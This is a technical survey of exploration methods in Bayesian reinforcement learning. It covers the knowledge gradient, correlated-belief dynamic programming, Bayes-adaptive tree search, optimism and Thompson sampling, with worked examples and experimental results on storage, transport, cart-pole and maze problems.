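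Drawing fewer outcomes saves time but can miss rare good ones. With K = 5, there is about a one in three chance that none of the imagined payments from Work is high enough to change the plan. The agent then scores Work at 98.81 and goes home, where it will learn nothing more. With K = 30, that chance falls to about 0.1%.

The agent can also start each new solution from the old values, since one observation usually changes them little. If the imagined payment leaves the estimate for Work below 0.99, as it does about 80% of the time, a single pass confirms that the old values still hold. Starting from the old values helps less when the plan changes. If the new estimate is 1.1, the value of the field should rise from 99 to 110, and value iteration needs about 700 passes to get within 0.01 of the answer, compared with about 930 from zero. *Monte-Carlo utility estimates for Bayesian reinforcement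 learning* (2013) applies the same idea to sampled MDPs. The agent draws one MDP per step and adjusts its existing approximation towards that MDP's values. This should work nearly as well as using many samples if the belief changes slowly, but the agent must still compute one value function at every step.

Updating only the states near the observation takes even less computation, but the agent must not stop too early. A single Bellman update in the field applies a higher estimate for Work to only one extra step of work, so the average rise is 0.025 instead of 2.46. Work then scores 98.83 and the agent goes home. Each further update adds another step of higher income, and it takes nine before Work scores above Return. Prioritized sweeping, which Dearden and colleagues used to repair sampled MDPs, has the same weakness if the agent stops it too early.

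### Beliefs about the value function

In many practical problems, the agent knows the transition probabilities or has a simulator that can sample from them, but there are too many states to solve the process even once. Approximate dynamic programming instead simulates a path through the states and improves the value estimates along the way. The agent is then uncertain about the values themselves, because it has not visited most states.

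Greedy choice fails here much as it does in an unknown MDP. Powell and Ryzhov (2018), in the draft second edition of their textbook *Optimal Learning*, simulate a truck driver who picks the load with the highest sum of profit and estimated value of the destination. Visited cities have acquired positive values while unvisited ones still have low starting values, so the driver ends up traveling among the same seven of the 30 cities.

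Ryzhov and Powell (2010), in *Approximate dynamic programming with correlated Bayesian beliefs*, put a joint normal belief on the values of all the states and used KG to decide where to go next. Ryzhov, Mes, Powell and van den Berg developed the method further in *Bayesian Exploration for Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2019). They attached the values to post-decision states, which describe the situation just after a decision and before the next chance event. For example, if the agent charges a battery from 40% to 50%, the post-decision state is a 50% charge at today's price, and the price changes afterwards.

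The joint belief lets one visit inform the agent about many states. Suppose the agent visits post-decision state x and obtains a sampled value v, which it treats as the true value plus noise with variance τ². For any post-decision states y and z, the update is

new mean(y) = mean(y) + (v − mean(x)) · cov(y, x)/(var(x) + τ²)

new cov(y, z) = cov(y, z) − cov(y, x) · cov(x, z)/(var(x) + τ²)

Suppose the agent estimates the value of a 50% charge at 100 and the value of a 60% charge at 110, each with a standard deviation of 10, and its beliefs about the two have a correlation of 0.8. The noise variance is 300. If a visit to the 50% charge produces a sampled value of 140, the first estimate rises to 110 and the second to 118. The variance falls from 100 to 75 for the first and from 100 to 84 for the second.

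The sampled value can be biased because the agent computes it partly from its own estimates for the next state, as in Bayesian Q-learning, and any errors in those estimates carry over. If Work really yielded 1.5, the field would be worth 150. An agent that still valued the field at 99 would compute a sampled value of 1.5 + 0.99 × 99 = 99.51 from a typical payment. The agent would then take this as evidence for a value near 99.5 and reduce the variance. Powell and Ryzhov formally avoid the problem by assuming an unbiased prior, and they call their further assumption that observations are independent and identically distributed "somewhat heroic".

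### The knowledge gradient with a physical state

Suppose the agent is considering a decision that leads to post-decision state x. Chance then produces a next state s′, where the agent has to choose again. For each action y available in s′, let v_y be the post-decision state that follows. The estimated action value and its sensitivity to the observation at x are

a_y = reward of y + γ · mean(v_y)

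b_y = γ · cov(v_y, x)/√(var(x) + τ²)

The value of y after the observation is a_y + b_y Z, where Z is the same standard normal variable for every action. KG is therefore the correlated-belief formula applied to the choice in s′:

KG(x, s′) = E[ max (a_y + b_y Z) ] − max a_y

In the battery example, suppose the agent visits the 50% charge level and then has two actions in the next state. One has a known value of 100. The other charges the battery to 60% and has an estimated value of 98 after the cost of the electricity. Its b is 0.99 × 80/20 = 3.96, which gives a KG of about 0.78. If beliefs about the two charge levels were independent, b and KG would both be zero. With independent beliefs, information about x is useful at the next decision only if the agent can return to x immediately. Correlated beliefs do part of what solving the process again does in the model-based method, because they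 carry the effect of an observation to other states.

The online rule chooses the decision with the highest

reward + γ · [ mean(x) + Σ P(s′ | x) · KG(x, s′) ]

Powell and Ryzhov's printed version lacks the γ in front of the KG term, though their derivation includes it. At a discount factor of 0.99, the omission makes little difference. If the agent cannot list all the next states, it can simulate 20 or 30 of them and average their KGs. Powell and Ryzhov also define an offline rule for learning good estimates before rewards count. It drops the reward and the current estimate and chooses by average KG alone.

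A full table of covariances becomes too large as the number of states grows, since 10,000 states need about 50 million separate entries. One alternative represents each value as a weighted sum of a few features, such as the charge, the price and their squares. The agent then keeps a joint belief about the weights, so states with similar features have correlated values. Hierarchical aggregation instead groups the states at several levels of detail and takes a weighted average of the groups' estimates. A coarse group has many observations but mixes different states, so its weight depends on both its variance and its estimated bias.

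In most applications, the noise variance τ² is also unknown. Ryzhov, Mes and colleagues (2019) also give a version that learns it with a normal-gamma belief. A Student's t-distribution then replaces the normal distribution in the KG formula. Its heavier tails make large revisions more likely, so KG tends to be higher and the agent explores more, with almost no extra computation.

### Why the offline rule visits every state

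Ryzhov, Mes and colleagues prove that the offline rule visits every state infinitely often. The argument extends the one for ranking and selection, in which a neglected alternative eventually has the highest KG. Each visit to a post-decision state multiplies its variance by τ²/(variance + τ²), so if the agent kept returning to a state indefinitely, that state's variance and its covariances with all other states would fall to zero. The variances and covariances among neglected states would settle at non-zero limits. An action leading towards those states would therefore keep a KG above some positive number, and the rule would eventually choose it.

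The proof requires a prior in which the states' values are correlated but no state's value is fully determined by the others. It also requires that some state the agent keeps visiting can lead to a neglected one. Each state must have an action whose estimated value the observation does not affect, so that new information about the other actions can change the choice.

Visiting every state does not ensure correct values, because the proof treats biased samples as unbiased measurements. The proof also gives no bound on how long the visits take. It doesn't apply to the online rule, since a difference in reward can outweigh a small positive knowledge gradient forever.

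### Tests on storage and transport problems

Powell and Ryzhov tested both rules on a problem in which an agent uses a 35-megawatt-hour battery to buy and sell electricity at a fluctuating price. At each step, the agent can charge or discharge the battery by up to half its capacity. The offline objective is the profit the learned policy earns after training, with its estimates fixed, and the online objective is the profit during learning. The figures below are averages over several hundred problems. The comparison rule, ε-greedy, usually takes the action that looks best but occasionally picks one at random.

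| Method | Offline objective | Online objective | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline KG, six features | 1,136 | −342 | 0.205 |
| Online KG, six features | 871 | 45 | 0.205 |
| Offline KG, table | 210 | −277 | 0.025 |
| Online KG, table | 79 | 160 | 0.025 |
| ε-greedy, six features | −476 | −329 | close to 0 |

Each KG rule did better than the other on the objective it was designed for, whether values were represented with features or a table. The features helped most when the agent could train first, probably because they generalize quickly from few observations. The table did better when profits counted during learning. The largest standard error is 28, which is small compared with these differences.

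The comparison with ε-greedy is less informative. Powell and Ryzhov note that ε-greedy needs almost no computing time and could perhaps run for more iterations. They tried it only with the features, so the results don't show how it would do with a table. They also started the features' constant term high to make the agent less likely to get stuck in a few states, so some of the exploration may come from this optimistic start rather than from KG. They add that tuning the noise variance or the initial covariances can often improve performance greatly, and that poorly chosen features can prevent the estimates from converging under any exploration rule.

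Ryzhov, Mes and colleagues used a wider set of problems. The first was again a storage problem with a random price. In the second, a wind farm and a battery had to meet a constant demand, and the agent decided how much power to send along each route. In the third, a truck driver chose loads on a 16 × 16 grid of locations, with three trailer types and seven days of the week, for a total of 5,376 combinations. In the last, a freight company with 12 destinations decided which containers to send at once and which to hold back for a fuller vehicle.

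The KG agent simulated 30 next states for each candidate decision. Its competitors included a tuned ε-greedy rule and an adaptation of VPI. In 2010 Ryzhov and Powell described KG as the only method able to handle correlated beliefs, but the 2019 version of VPI can use them too. Ryzhov, Mes and colleagues conclude that KG is highly competitive but needs more computation. In the freight problem, KG took a lot of computation with the richer of two feature sets, but with the simpler set it still did better than the other rules did with the richer one.

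The VPI rule in these tests may have been weaker than it needed to be, because its formula measures how far an action is from the best using only the estimated values of the post-decision states, without the immediate rewards. Suppose selling electricity earns 30 now and leaves a battery worth 70, while waiting earns nothing and leaves a battery worth 100. With a discount factor close to 1, the two actions are almost equally good, but the formula puts them 30 apart, which makes their bonuses too small. This could make a considerable difference in the storage problems, where every sale gives up future value for present income.

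### Balancing a pole on a cart

Van den Berg's *Aggregation-Based Learning in the Inverted Pendulum Problem* applies KG to a standard control task, in which a simulated cart has to keep a hinged pole upright on a track 4.8 metres long. Every 0.02 seconds the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. It fails if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves the track, and the simulation then restarts from a balanced position. The agent has no model of the physics and receives a penalty only when it fails.

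The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. Van den Berg divided each variable into 64 intervals at the finest level, which makes almost 17 million cells, and merged these cells over six coarser levels. After a failure, the agent updated every state it had visited on the way, with larger penalties for the states closest to the failure.

Each exploration rule had 100 runs, each lasting 50,000 steps, or 1,000 simulated seconds. The first column of results gives the average discounted reward after van den Berg multiplied every penalty by 100. Standard errors are in brackets.

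| Exploration rule | Discounted reward | Failures per run |
|---|---|---|
| KG | −648 (21) | 97 (3) |
| ε-greedy, with fewer random actions over time | −941 (51) | 127 (9) |
| Random action 1% of the time | −993 (30) | 153 (8) |

KG had 23% fewer failures than the better of the two random rules, a difference of about three standard errors. The runs varied widely. In one ε-greedy run, the pole fell twice in the first three seconds and never again.

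The test follows the theory only loosely, because KG assumes that the agent learns something right after each action, and here it learned only from failures. Taken literally, the rule would make the agent drop the pole on purpose whenever it could, because a failure updates many states at once. Van den Berg instead calculated KG as if each observation arrived immediately, and argued that the delay matters little when runs are short and the discount factor is 0.9999. The results therefore support the formula as a practical guide to exploration.

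They also show little about how well the controller eventually performs. In 1983, Barto, Sutton and Anderson described a neural network that kept the pole up for more than half an hour after fewer than 100 failures. Van den Berg leaves open whether approximate dynamic programming can match that.

### Choosing among stored policies

An agent that already has good policies for similar tasks can explore without planning. *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2015) gives the agent a library of policies and a record of how each performs on several known types of task. When the agent meets a new task, it picks one policy, follows it for a whole episode, and uses the result to update its belief about the task's type. The MDP becomes a bandit in which each arm is a complete policy. In the home-and-field process, walking to the field, working ten times and returning would be a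 single arm, so one score would include both the reward lost by walking and the information gained from the payments.

The agent scores each policy by the online KG rule for bandits, with H equal to the number of episodes left after the current one. Suppose a task is equally likely to be of type 1 or type 2. Policy A earns 10 on type 1 and nothing on type 2, for an expected return of 5, and policy B earns 6 on both. One episode with A reveals the type, after which the agent can earn 10 on type 1 with A or 6 on type 2 with B, an average of 8. This is 2 more than the agent can expect without knowing the type, so the KG of A is 2. B has a KG of zero because it reveals nothing. A therefore scores 5 + 2H and B scores 6, so the agent should try A if at least one more episode follows.

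The published formula gives a different answer because it averages the updated beliefs over all possible results before finding the best policy. The average of the updated beliefs always equals the current belief, so in the example both types would still have a probability of one half, B would still look best, and the KG of A would be zero. The agent has to find the best policy for each possible result and then average the values of those policies. It is unclear which calculation the experiments used.

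Rosman and colleagues compared six selection rules on a simulated wildlife reserve with 68 locations where poachers might be. In each episode, a base station sent a drone to one location and received a noisy signal that was stronger near the poachers. KG settled on a policy after about 15 episodes. So did a rule that sampled a task type from the belief and a rule that favoured policies expected to reduce uncertainty about the type. An ε-greedy rule with 30% random choices had not settled after 50 episodes, and trying every policy in turn would have taken 68.

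The fastest rule was the one Rosman and colleagues call expected improvement, although by their formula it picks the policy most likely to beat the current best expected return and ignores the size of the improvement. The main comparison covers only ten random tasks, but this rule also did best in a second test that varied the library size and the number of episodes, with 200 trials for each combination. Rosman and colleagues measure every loss against the best policy in the library, so a rule can score perfectly even if no stored policy suits the new task well.

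## When a single observation looks worthless

The knowledge gradient values an observation by how much it could change the agent's decision on its own. It therefore undervalues observations that change the decision only in combination, and it gives no value to moves that only bring the agent closer to an observation.

### Observations that pay off only together

In the example without the walk, the agent can pick Stay or Work at every step. Stay yields 1, and the belief about Work has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.5. If the standard deviation of the noise is raised from 1 to 5, the first payment would have to exceed 21 to lift the estimate for Work above 1. The agent gives this a probability of about 0.00003, so the KG of Work is only about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

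The average of 25 such payments has noise with a standard deviation of 5/√25 = 1. Together they are therefore worth exactly as much as one payment with the original noise, about 0.0227. For n payments, the agent uses the same normal formula with τ² divided by n:

s² = σ⁴/(σ² + τ²/n)

| Number of payments | Value of seeing them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003 |
| 2 | 0.00004 |
| 5 | 0.0014 |
| 10 | 0.0065 |
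| 25 | 0.0227 |
| 100 | 0.0630 |

The second observation adds more than 100 times as much value as the first. The value added by each observation keeps growing until about the twelfth and then shrinks, so the total value follows an S-shaped curve.

With a discount factor of 0.999, working 25 times costs about 4.9 in lost income and increases later income by about 22.1 on average. But the online KG rule compares the 0.2 lost on the first payment with H × KG, which is 999 × 3 × 10⁻⁷, or about 0.0003. The agent therefore stays, learns nothing, and makes the same comparison at every later step. It would try Work only if H were above 600,000.

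Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, analysed this effect for agents that measure first and choose once. They showed that returns diminish once the agent has measured each alternative often enough, but can increase before then, typically because one result provides too little information to change the choice. Powell and Ryzhov compare this to judging a new player by whether the team wins a single game. Even in their example of diminishing returns, with a prior standard deviation of 1.5, noise of 1 and a gap of 5, the second observation adds about three times as much as the first.

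Increasing returns can make it better to ignore some alternatives. Suppose an agent has 50 measurements to divide among 50 initially identical alternatives, and the noise variance is 16 times the prior variance. If it measures each alternative once and picks the one with the best result, it can expect a true value about 0.55 prior standard deviations above the prior mean. If it instead picks eight alternatives arbitrarily and measures each six or seven times, it can expect about 0.75. When the noise variance is half the prior variance, measuring all 50 is better.

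Economists have studied increasing returns to information since a 1984 paper by Radner and Stiglitz. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that whether returns increase also depends on how one measures the amount of information. One natural measure always gives diminishing returns, while another almost never does. Bikhchandani and Mamer (2013), in *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss*, argue that general results require restrictions on the decision problem, and they use a quadratic loss. For example, if the agent had to report an estimate of Work's mean and were penalized by the squared error, each payment would reduce its expected loss, but by less than the payment before. By contrast, a choice between Stay and Work improves only if the estimate crosses 1.

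### An informative action with a knowledge gradient of zero

With rewards of 0 or 1, the KG of an uncertain arm can be exactly zero, as it was for advertisement A. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2017) gives an example with two arms. The first yields 1 with probability 1/2. The second yields 1 with probability either 3/4 or 1/4, and the agent assigns probability p to its being 3/4.

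If p is at most 1/4, a single success cannot raise the second arm's estimate above 1/2. The arm's KG is therefore zero, and the agent never tries it, however many plays remain. On average, the agent loses p/4 per play compared with one that knew which arm was better. The paper's formula for the updated estimate gives the probability of the better case instead, but the conclusion still holds because the estimate exceeds 1/2 exactly when that probability does.

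Suppose p is 0.2. The second arm's estimate is then 0.35, and it rises to 0.46 after one success and 0.60 after two. The agent could try the arm once, try it again only after a success, and commit to it only after two successes. This plan loses about 0.16 in expected reward over the first two plays and gains about 0.016 on each later play, so it increases total expected reward if at least 11 later plays remain.

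Observations from different actions can also be combined. In another of Russo and Van Roy's examples, exactly one of d components is valuable, and a safe option always yields 1/2. The agent can also test any k components together, which yields 1/k if the valuable component is among them and 0 otherwise. Testing half of the remaining candidates each time finds the component in log₂ d tests. But while more than two candidates remain, one such test cannot identify the component, so the safe option is still the best immediate choice afterward and the test's KG is zero. With plenty of plays left, the KG agent checks the components one at a time. With 1,024 components, it needs about 500 tests on average instead of 10.

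Russo and Van Roy use these examples to motivate information-directed sampling, which weighs expected loss against information about which action is best.

### A guarantee that depends on diminishing returns

Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, give a bound for the case in which returns do diminish. They consider an agent that makes N measurements and then one choice, and they assume that the value of information is submodular. This means that adding a given measurement to a larger set never increases the value by more than adding it to a smaller set. Under this assumption, the KG agent achieves at least

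1 − ((N − 1)/N)ᴺ

of the best possible value. The fraction is 75% for two measurements and 65% for ten, and it falls towards 63.2% as N grows. The argument is that some available measurement must provide at least 1/N of the value that the agent still lacks. Each KG step therefore closes at least 1/N of the remaining gap.

Wang and Powell call the value in this bound the prior-value. They average the value of each possible allocation of measurements over all the data it could produce, then weight that average by the probability that the policy ends up with that allocation. This ignores the connection between the data and the allocation, so the prior-value excludes the benefit an agent gets from repeating a measurement only after an encouraging result.

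The assumption is also hard to satisfy. In the example with noise of 5, the second payment adds far more than the first, so the bound does not apply. Wang and Powell prove submodularity for two alternatives with equal prior means, but the bound adds little there because, as they note, KG is already optimal for any number of measurements when there are only two alternatives. They also derive conditions for two alternatives with unequal means, but they have no simple formula to check for larger problems.

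A stronger version of the assumption requires returns to diminish after every possible sequence of results. Wang and Powell prove that this stronger version fails for all independent normal beliefs with noisy measurements. In the original example, with noise of 1, a first payment of 1.8 would raise the estimate for Work to 1. The KG of observing a second payment would then be about 0.073, more than three times that of observing the first, because Work and Stay would look equally good.

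### Information several moves away

In the full home-and-field process, with noise of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, both actions at home have a KG of zero. Yet going to the field, working once and then deciding is better than staying. From the field, working once and then deciding is worth 101.25, and the walk delays this by one step:

value of Go at home = 0.99 × 101.25 ≈ 100.23

Staying forever is worth 100. Walking for one payment is only slightly better than that, while the plan with ten payments is worth 104.30. The KG agent chooses neither plan because its calculation ends after the walk, before the first payment.

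An agent may also fail to explore because it is pessimistic about uncertainty. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) describes an agent that can take a safe reward or probe. Probing earns no reward but leads to a state that reveals which of two MDPs is real. One more unrewarded move then leads to a reward of 1 per step in the good MDP but to no reward in the bad one, where the agent does better to take the safe reward.

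Suppose the two MDPs are equally likely, the safe income is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. Playing safe forever is worth 5. A KG agent would value probing at 0.9 × (½ × 9 + ½ × 5) = 6.3 and would probe at once. The agent in the example instead values each action by a fixed low quantile of its possible outcomes. Any quantile at or below the median gives the bad outcome, so probing appears to be worth only 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The agent plays safe, which leaves its belief unchanged, so it plays safe again. If the good MDP is real, its plan is worth 3.1 less than the best plan at every step. Song and colleagues call this a self-confirming trap. In their algorithm, the agent starts with low quantiles and later raises them for actions it has rarely tried.

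### Valuing a batch or a whole plan

Frazier and Powell's remedy for increasing returns, called KG*, considers repeated measurements of the same alternative. For each alternative, the agent finds the number of measurements with the highest average value per measurement:

KG* = max over n of v(n)/n

The value of n measurements is v(n). For Work with noise of 5, the average value per measurement, v(n)/n, is highest at 28 payments, where it is about 0.00091. That is about 2,800 times the value of the first payment alone. At a discount factor of 0.999, the batch adds about 0.9 per payment to later income, which exceeds the cost of 0.2, so the agent should work.

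The calculation takes little compute when beliefs are normally distributed, but it assumes that the agent has time for the whole batch. If only ten plays remain, the value of a batch of 28 is irrelevant. Powell and Ryzhov suggest replacing the best n with an adjustable number, so that the agent values each measurement as if it were that many times as precise. Someone then has to tune this number by simulation for each type of problem and budget.

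KG* also considers only repetitions of one action. It doesn't help in the search among 1,024 components, where tests have no noise and repeating one reveals nothing new. It also doesn't help at home, because repeating Stay never produces a payment.

The agent can instead value a whole exploratory plan, including the walk. Suppose it goes to the field, works n times and then commits to Work or Return. With sₙ for the standard deviation of the change in its estimate after n payments, and f for the function in the KG formula, the plan's value from home is

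0.99 × [ 0.8 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)/0.01 + 0.99ⁿ × (99 + 100 · sₙ · f(−0.19/sₙ)) ]

The bracketed terms are the expected rewards during the trial and the discounted value of the decision that follows. Because "stay forever" is one of the plans, the agent does not expect to lose by exploring.

The difficulty is finding good plans to evaluate. With four actions, there are more than a million sequences of ten moves. A fixed sequence also prevents the agent from responding to what it observes, for example by leaving the field early after several bad payments.

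### Looking ahead through sampled outcomes

A more general approach extends KG's single update to several steps. When the agent is at home, two steps are enough. It considers Go, then Work, updates its belief for each possible payment, and solves the mean model under each new belief. This gives Go the value of 100.23 above. If the field were one move further away, the agent would need a third step.

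Kearns, Mansour and Ng introduced sparse sampling in 1999. It limits the number of branches by drawing only a few outcomes for each action. The agent then works backwards from the end of the tree, averaging over outcomes and taking the best action at each decision. The amount of computation still grows quickly with depth. With two actions and five outcomes for each, every additional step multiplies the number of branches by ten.

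Guez and colleagues explain that later methods expand only the promising parts of the tree. In 2005, Wang, Lizotte and colleagues chose the actions to expand by drawing an MDP from the belief at each node and solving it. Asmuth and Littman's BFS3 stores upper and lower bounds on each node's value. It follows the action with the highest upper bound and the outcome with the widest gap between its bounds.

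BFS3 works poorly in mazes where the first reward is many moves away. Until the search has expanded the whole tree to that depth, a large reward remains possible on every branch, so all the upper bounds stay too high, even after a simulation finds the exit by chance.

### One step of Bayes-adaptive tree search

Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning (BAMCP), by Guez and colleagues, uses average simulated returns instead of bounds. Each node of its tree represents a physical state and the history that led to it. The original version assumes known rewards and unknown transitions, which is common in Bayesian reinforcement learning according to *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018).

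The home-and-field process fits this form if we simplify the payments to "high" and "low" and treat each as a transition to a differently labelled copy of the field with a known reward. We need to simplify them because two simulations would almost never produce the same normally distributed payment. Each simulation from home then has five steps.

1. The agent draws one MDP from its current posterior. Suppose high payments are common in this draw.
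2. Starting at home, it picks the action with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N/Nₐ). Here Q is the average return from that action so far, N is the number of earlier visits to the node, Nₐ is the number of times the agent tried the action there, and c controls how widely it searches.
3. It draws the outcome from the sampled MDP and moves to the matching node. If it picks Go and then Work, it will probably reach the node for a high payment.
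4. When it reaches a node for the first time, it adds the node to the tree. From there, it follows a simple default policy until discounting makes further rewards negligible.
5. It works back along its path and includes the discounted return that followed each action in that action's average.

The agent repeats the simulation until its time runs out, then takes the action with the highest average simulated return from its current state. After observing the real outcome, it updates its posterior and searches again.

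The second term in step 2 prevents the search from abandoning an action too early. Suppose c is 5 and the agent has tried Stay 6 times with an average of 100 and Go 4 times with an average of 98. Stay scores 103.1 and Go scores 101.8, so the next simulation tries Stay. If the averages don't change by the time Stay has 16 tries, Go scores 102.3 and Stay scores 102.2, so the agent simulates Go again. The extra simulation uses only computing time, because the agent has not yet moved.

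### Why the agent need not update its belief inside the tree

The agent draws an MDP only at the start of each simulation and never applies Bayes' rule further down the tree. Each node still has the correct belief, because simulations reach a history more often when the drawn MDP makes that history likely.

In the machine example, half the simulations use a reliable machine that never breaks down, and half use one that has a 0.1 chance of breaking down at each step. All the reliable machines reach the node "still running after ten steps", but only about 35% of the others do. Reliable machines therefore make up 1/(1 + 0.35), or about 74%, of the simulations at that node, which is the posterior probability given by Bayes' rule.

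*Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the proof and notes that it requires the choice of action at each node not to depend on which MDP the agent drew. This condition also prevents the error in the mean optimal action value, because the agent must make one choice at home for all the sampled MDPs. The agent can respond to the quality of Work only after the simulated payments have separated the histories.

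Guez and colleagues save further time by drawing only the transition probabilities that a simulation needs. In the maze, this makes the search about 35 times faster. Their default policy uses Q-learning values from the agent's real experience half the time and takes random actions otherwise. This directs simulations towards rewards the agent has already found while still letting them go elsewhere.

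With enough simulations and a suitable c, the estimated value converges to within a chosen precision of the Bayes-adaptive value. But there is no useful guarantee for a limited number of simulations. The search can take a very long time if the best plan lies in a part of the tree where most returns are low.

The search also needs many simulations to separate actions with nearly equal values. Guez and colleagues tested a choice between a certain reward of 0.5 and an arm with 17 successes and 19 failures, including those from the prior. At a discount factor of 0.95, the optimal values are 10.088 for the uncertain arm and 10.084 for the certain reward.

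### Results on mazes and grids

Guez and colleagues compared BAMCP with BFS3 and two methods that do not search a tree of beliefs: SBOSS, which combines several sampled MDPs optimistically, and BEB, which adds a bonus for rarely tried actions to the mean model. On each grid, the only reward is in a state opposite the start. The table shows each method's average total reward at its best setting within a planning limit of 0.25 to 1.5 seconds per step.

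| Method | Double loop | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 grid | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965.2 |
| BFS3 | 382.2 | 66.0 | 10.4 | 240.9 |
| SBOSS | 371.5 | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671.3 |
| BEB | 386.0 | 67.5 | 10.0 | 184.6 |

The methods are almost equal on the loop. BAMCP has a much larger advantage on the 10 × 10 grid and in the maze, where the agent must travel further to find a reward. Its score in the maze is well above the 655 Strens obtained in the first phase with Q-learning and random actions. The other methods needed separate tuning for each task, while BAMCP gave similar results with different values of c. More planning time improved BAMCP but made SBOSS too optimistic, so it explored too much.

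The comparison does not include KG, so it cannot show how much a deeper search gains over a single step. In the same comparison, computation takes 1.5 seconds per step, so one run of 20,000 steps in the maze takes more than eight hours.

A second experiment used an infinite grid in which every row and every column has its own hidden parameter. The probability of a reward in a cell is the product of its row and column parameters, so each visit also provides information about distant cells. Methods that solve a complete sampled MDP cannot handle infinitely many states, and earlier tree searches would have to approximate a complicated posterior at every node. BAMCP approximates the posterior only at the root. Over the first 200 steps, it earned more reward when given more planning time, and less when Guez and colleagues gave it a wrong prior, with the row and column parameters swapped.

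### Later Bayes-adaptive methods

Researchers have since extended the approach beyond small tabular problems. The 2024 method applies Bayes-adaptive tree search to offline learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of past data. In *VariBASed*, de Vries, He and colleagues (2026) replace exact posteriors with learned approximations and plan with sequential Monte Carlo over simulated futures. They report that the method learns from less experience and runs faster than earlier methods on a single graphics processor, and that it makes good use of larger planning budgets.

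*Beyond Markovian* (2025) applies Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning to reasoning by language models. Its motivating example is a binary tree in which one unknown leaf has a reward and the agent can return to the root after each attempt. An agent that remembers which leaves it has ruled out always finds the reward, given enough time. The paper puts the success rate of the best policy without memory at 1 in 2ᵀ for a tree of depth T, or 1 in 1,024 for a depth of ten. That rate is correct for a policy that always makes the same turns, but a policy that turns at random has about a 63% chance of finding the reward in 1,024 attempts. Memory therefore helps much less than the paper's figure suggests.

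## Comparison with random exploration, optimism and Thompson sampling

With random exploration, optimism and Thompson sampling, the agent explores without estimating the value of an observation. In random exploration, it occasionally takes a random action. Under optimism, it assumes that uncertain rewards are as high as they plausibly could be. In Thompson sampling, it draws one MDP from its posterior and acts as if that MDP were the true one. These methods take less computation than Bayes-adaptive tree search, and they get the agent out of the home state, where it stays under one-step KG and VPI.

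### Occasional random actions

With probability 1 − ε, an ε-greedy agent takes the action that looks best, and otherwise it picks uniformly among all its actions. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the worse-looking action 5% of the time. To see a payment from Work, the home-and-field agent has to pick Go and then Work, although Stay looks better when it is at home and Return looks better when it is in the field. The probability of both choices in a row is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

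The first payment therefore comes after 420 steps on average, when a reward is worth only 1.5% as much as an immediate one. By then the agent has typically made 20 trips to the field, 19 of them without a payment, and has lost about 40 units of income. A single payment changes the agent's plan only a fifth of the time, so the agent usually goes home and starts again.

### Optimism

An optimistic agent gives each uncertain quantity a value near the top of its plausible range. In bandits, the rule UCB1 scores an arm by

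average reward + √(2 ln t / N)

where t is the number of plays so far and N is the number of times the agent has played the arm. The second term shrinks as the agent plays the arm and grows slowly while it does not, so the agent never gives up on an arm for good.

UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published in 2010, extends the idea to MDPs. The agent keeps a set of all the MDPs that fit its data reasonably well and finds the one with the highest optimal value. It follows the best policy for that MDP until it has doubled its visits to some state-action pair, then repeats the search. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, use a single estimated MDP instead and add a bonus b during value iteration:

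Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + b(s, a)

The hats mark estimates from the data. In an episode of H steps, the simplest bonus is roughly proportional to H/√N(s, a). In the UCBVI algorithm, Azar and colleagues reduce this bonus where the possible next states have similar values, because errors in the transition probabilities matter little there.

Suppose the home-and-field agent sets the reward for Work two standard deviations above its mean, at 1.8. The field is then worth 180 and Go is worth 178.2. Staying home one more step before going is worth 177.4, so the agent leaves at once. Unlike an agent that follows the mean optimal values, it plans in a single MDP in which the field is good, so waiting only delays the higher reward.

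Once in the field, the agent works until its upper bound falls below 0.99. After ten payments, this happens if its estimate is below about 0.46, whereas a KG agent would go home at any estimate below 0.87.

### Thompson sampling

In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one model from its posterior and acts as if it were true. Strens applied the idea to MDPs in 2000, with an agent that follows the best policy for each sampled model for a while before drawing again. In PSRL, the 2013 version by Osband, Russo and Van Roy, the agent draws a new model at the start of each episode.

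At home, the agent draws a value for μ and leaves if the value is above about 1.01, which happens with probability 0.34. It then works in the field for the rest of the episode. Staying home leaves its belief unchanged, so each new draw has the same chance of exceeding that threshold, and the agent spends an average of two episodes at home before its first trip.

The agent's performance depends on how long it keeps each draw. *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Li and colleagues, 2012) describes "thrashing", in which an agent that redraws too often keeps switching plans and makes no progress. An agent that redraws too rarely is slow to use what it learns. Strens recommended keeping each draw for about as long as the exploratory plans the task requires.

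Asmuth and colleagues propose BOSS, which combines sampling with optimism. The agent draws several MDPs and merges them into one in which, at every state, it chooses both an action and which draw's model of that action applies. It solves the merged MDP and takes the corresponding real actions. With five draws, there is an 87% chance that at least one makes the field worth visiting. The agent draws again only when its count for some state-action pair reaches a set number, such as 10. If none of the first five draws makes the field worth visiting, the agent stays home and draws five more after ten steps. If none of those does either, it never draws again and stays home forever. This happens with probability 1.6%, which is compatible with BOSS's guarantee because the guarantee holds only with high probability.

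### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy combine the cost of an action with the information it provides. Their agent chooses the probabilities π of its actions to minimize

Ψ(π) = Δ(π)² / g(π)

Here Δ(π) is the expected regret of the next action, the reward the agent loses by not knowing the best action. The information gain g(π) is the expected drop in the entropy of the agent's belief about which action is best. An observation can reduce this entropy even if it is too weak to change the next decision, so its information gain can be positive when its KG is zero.

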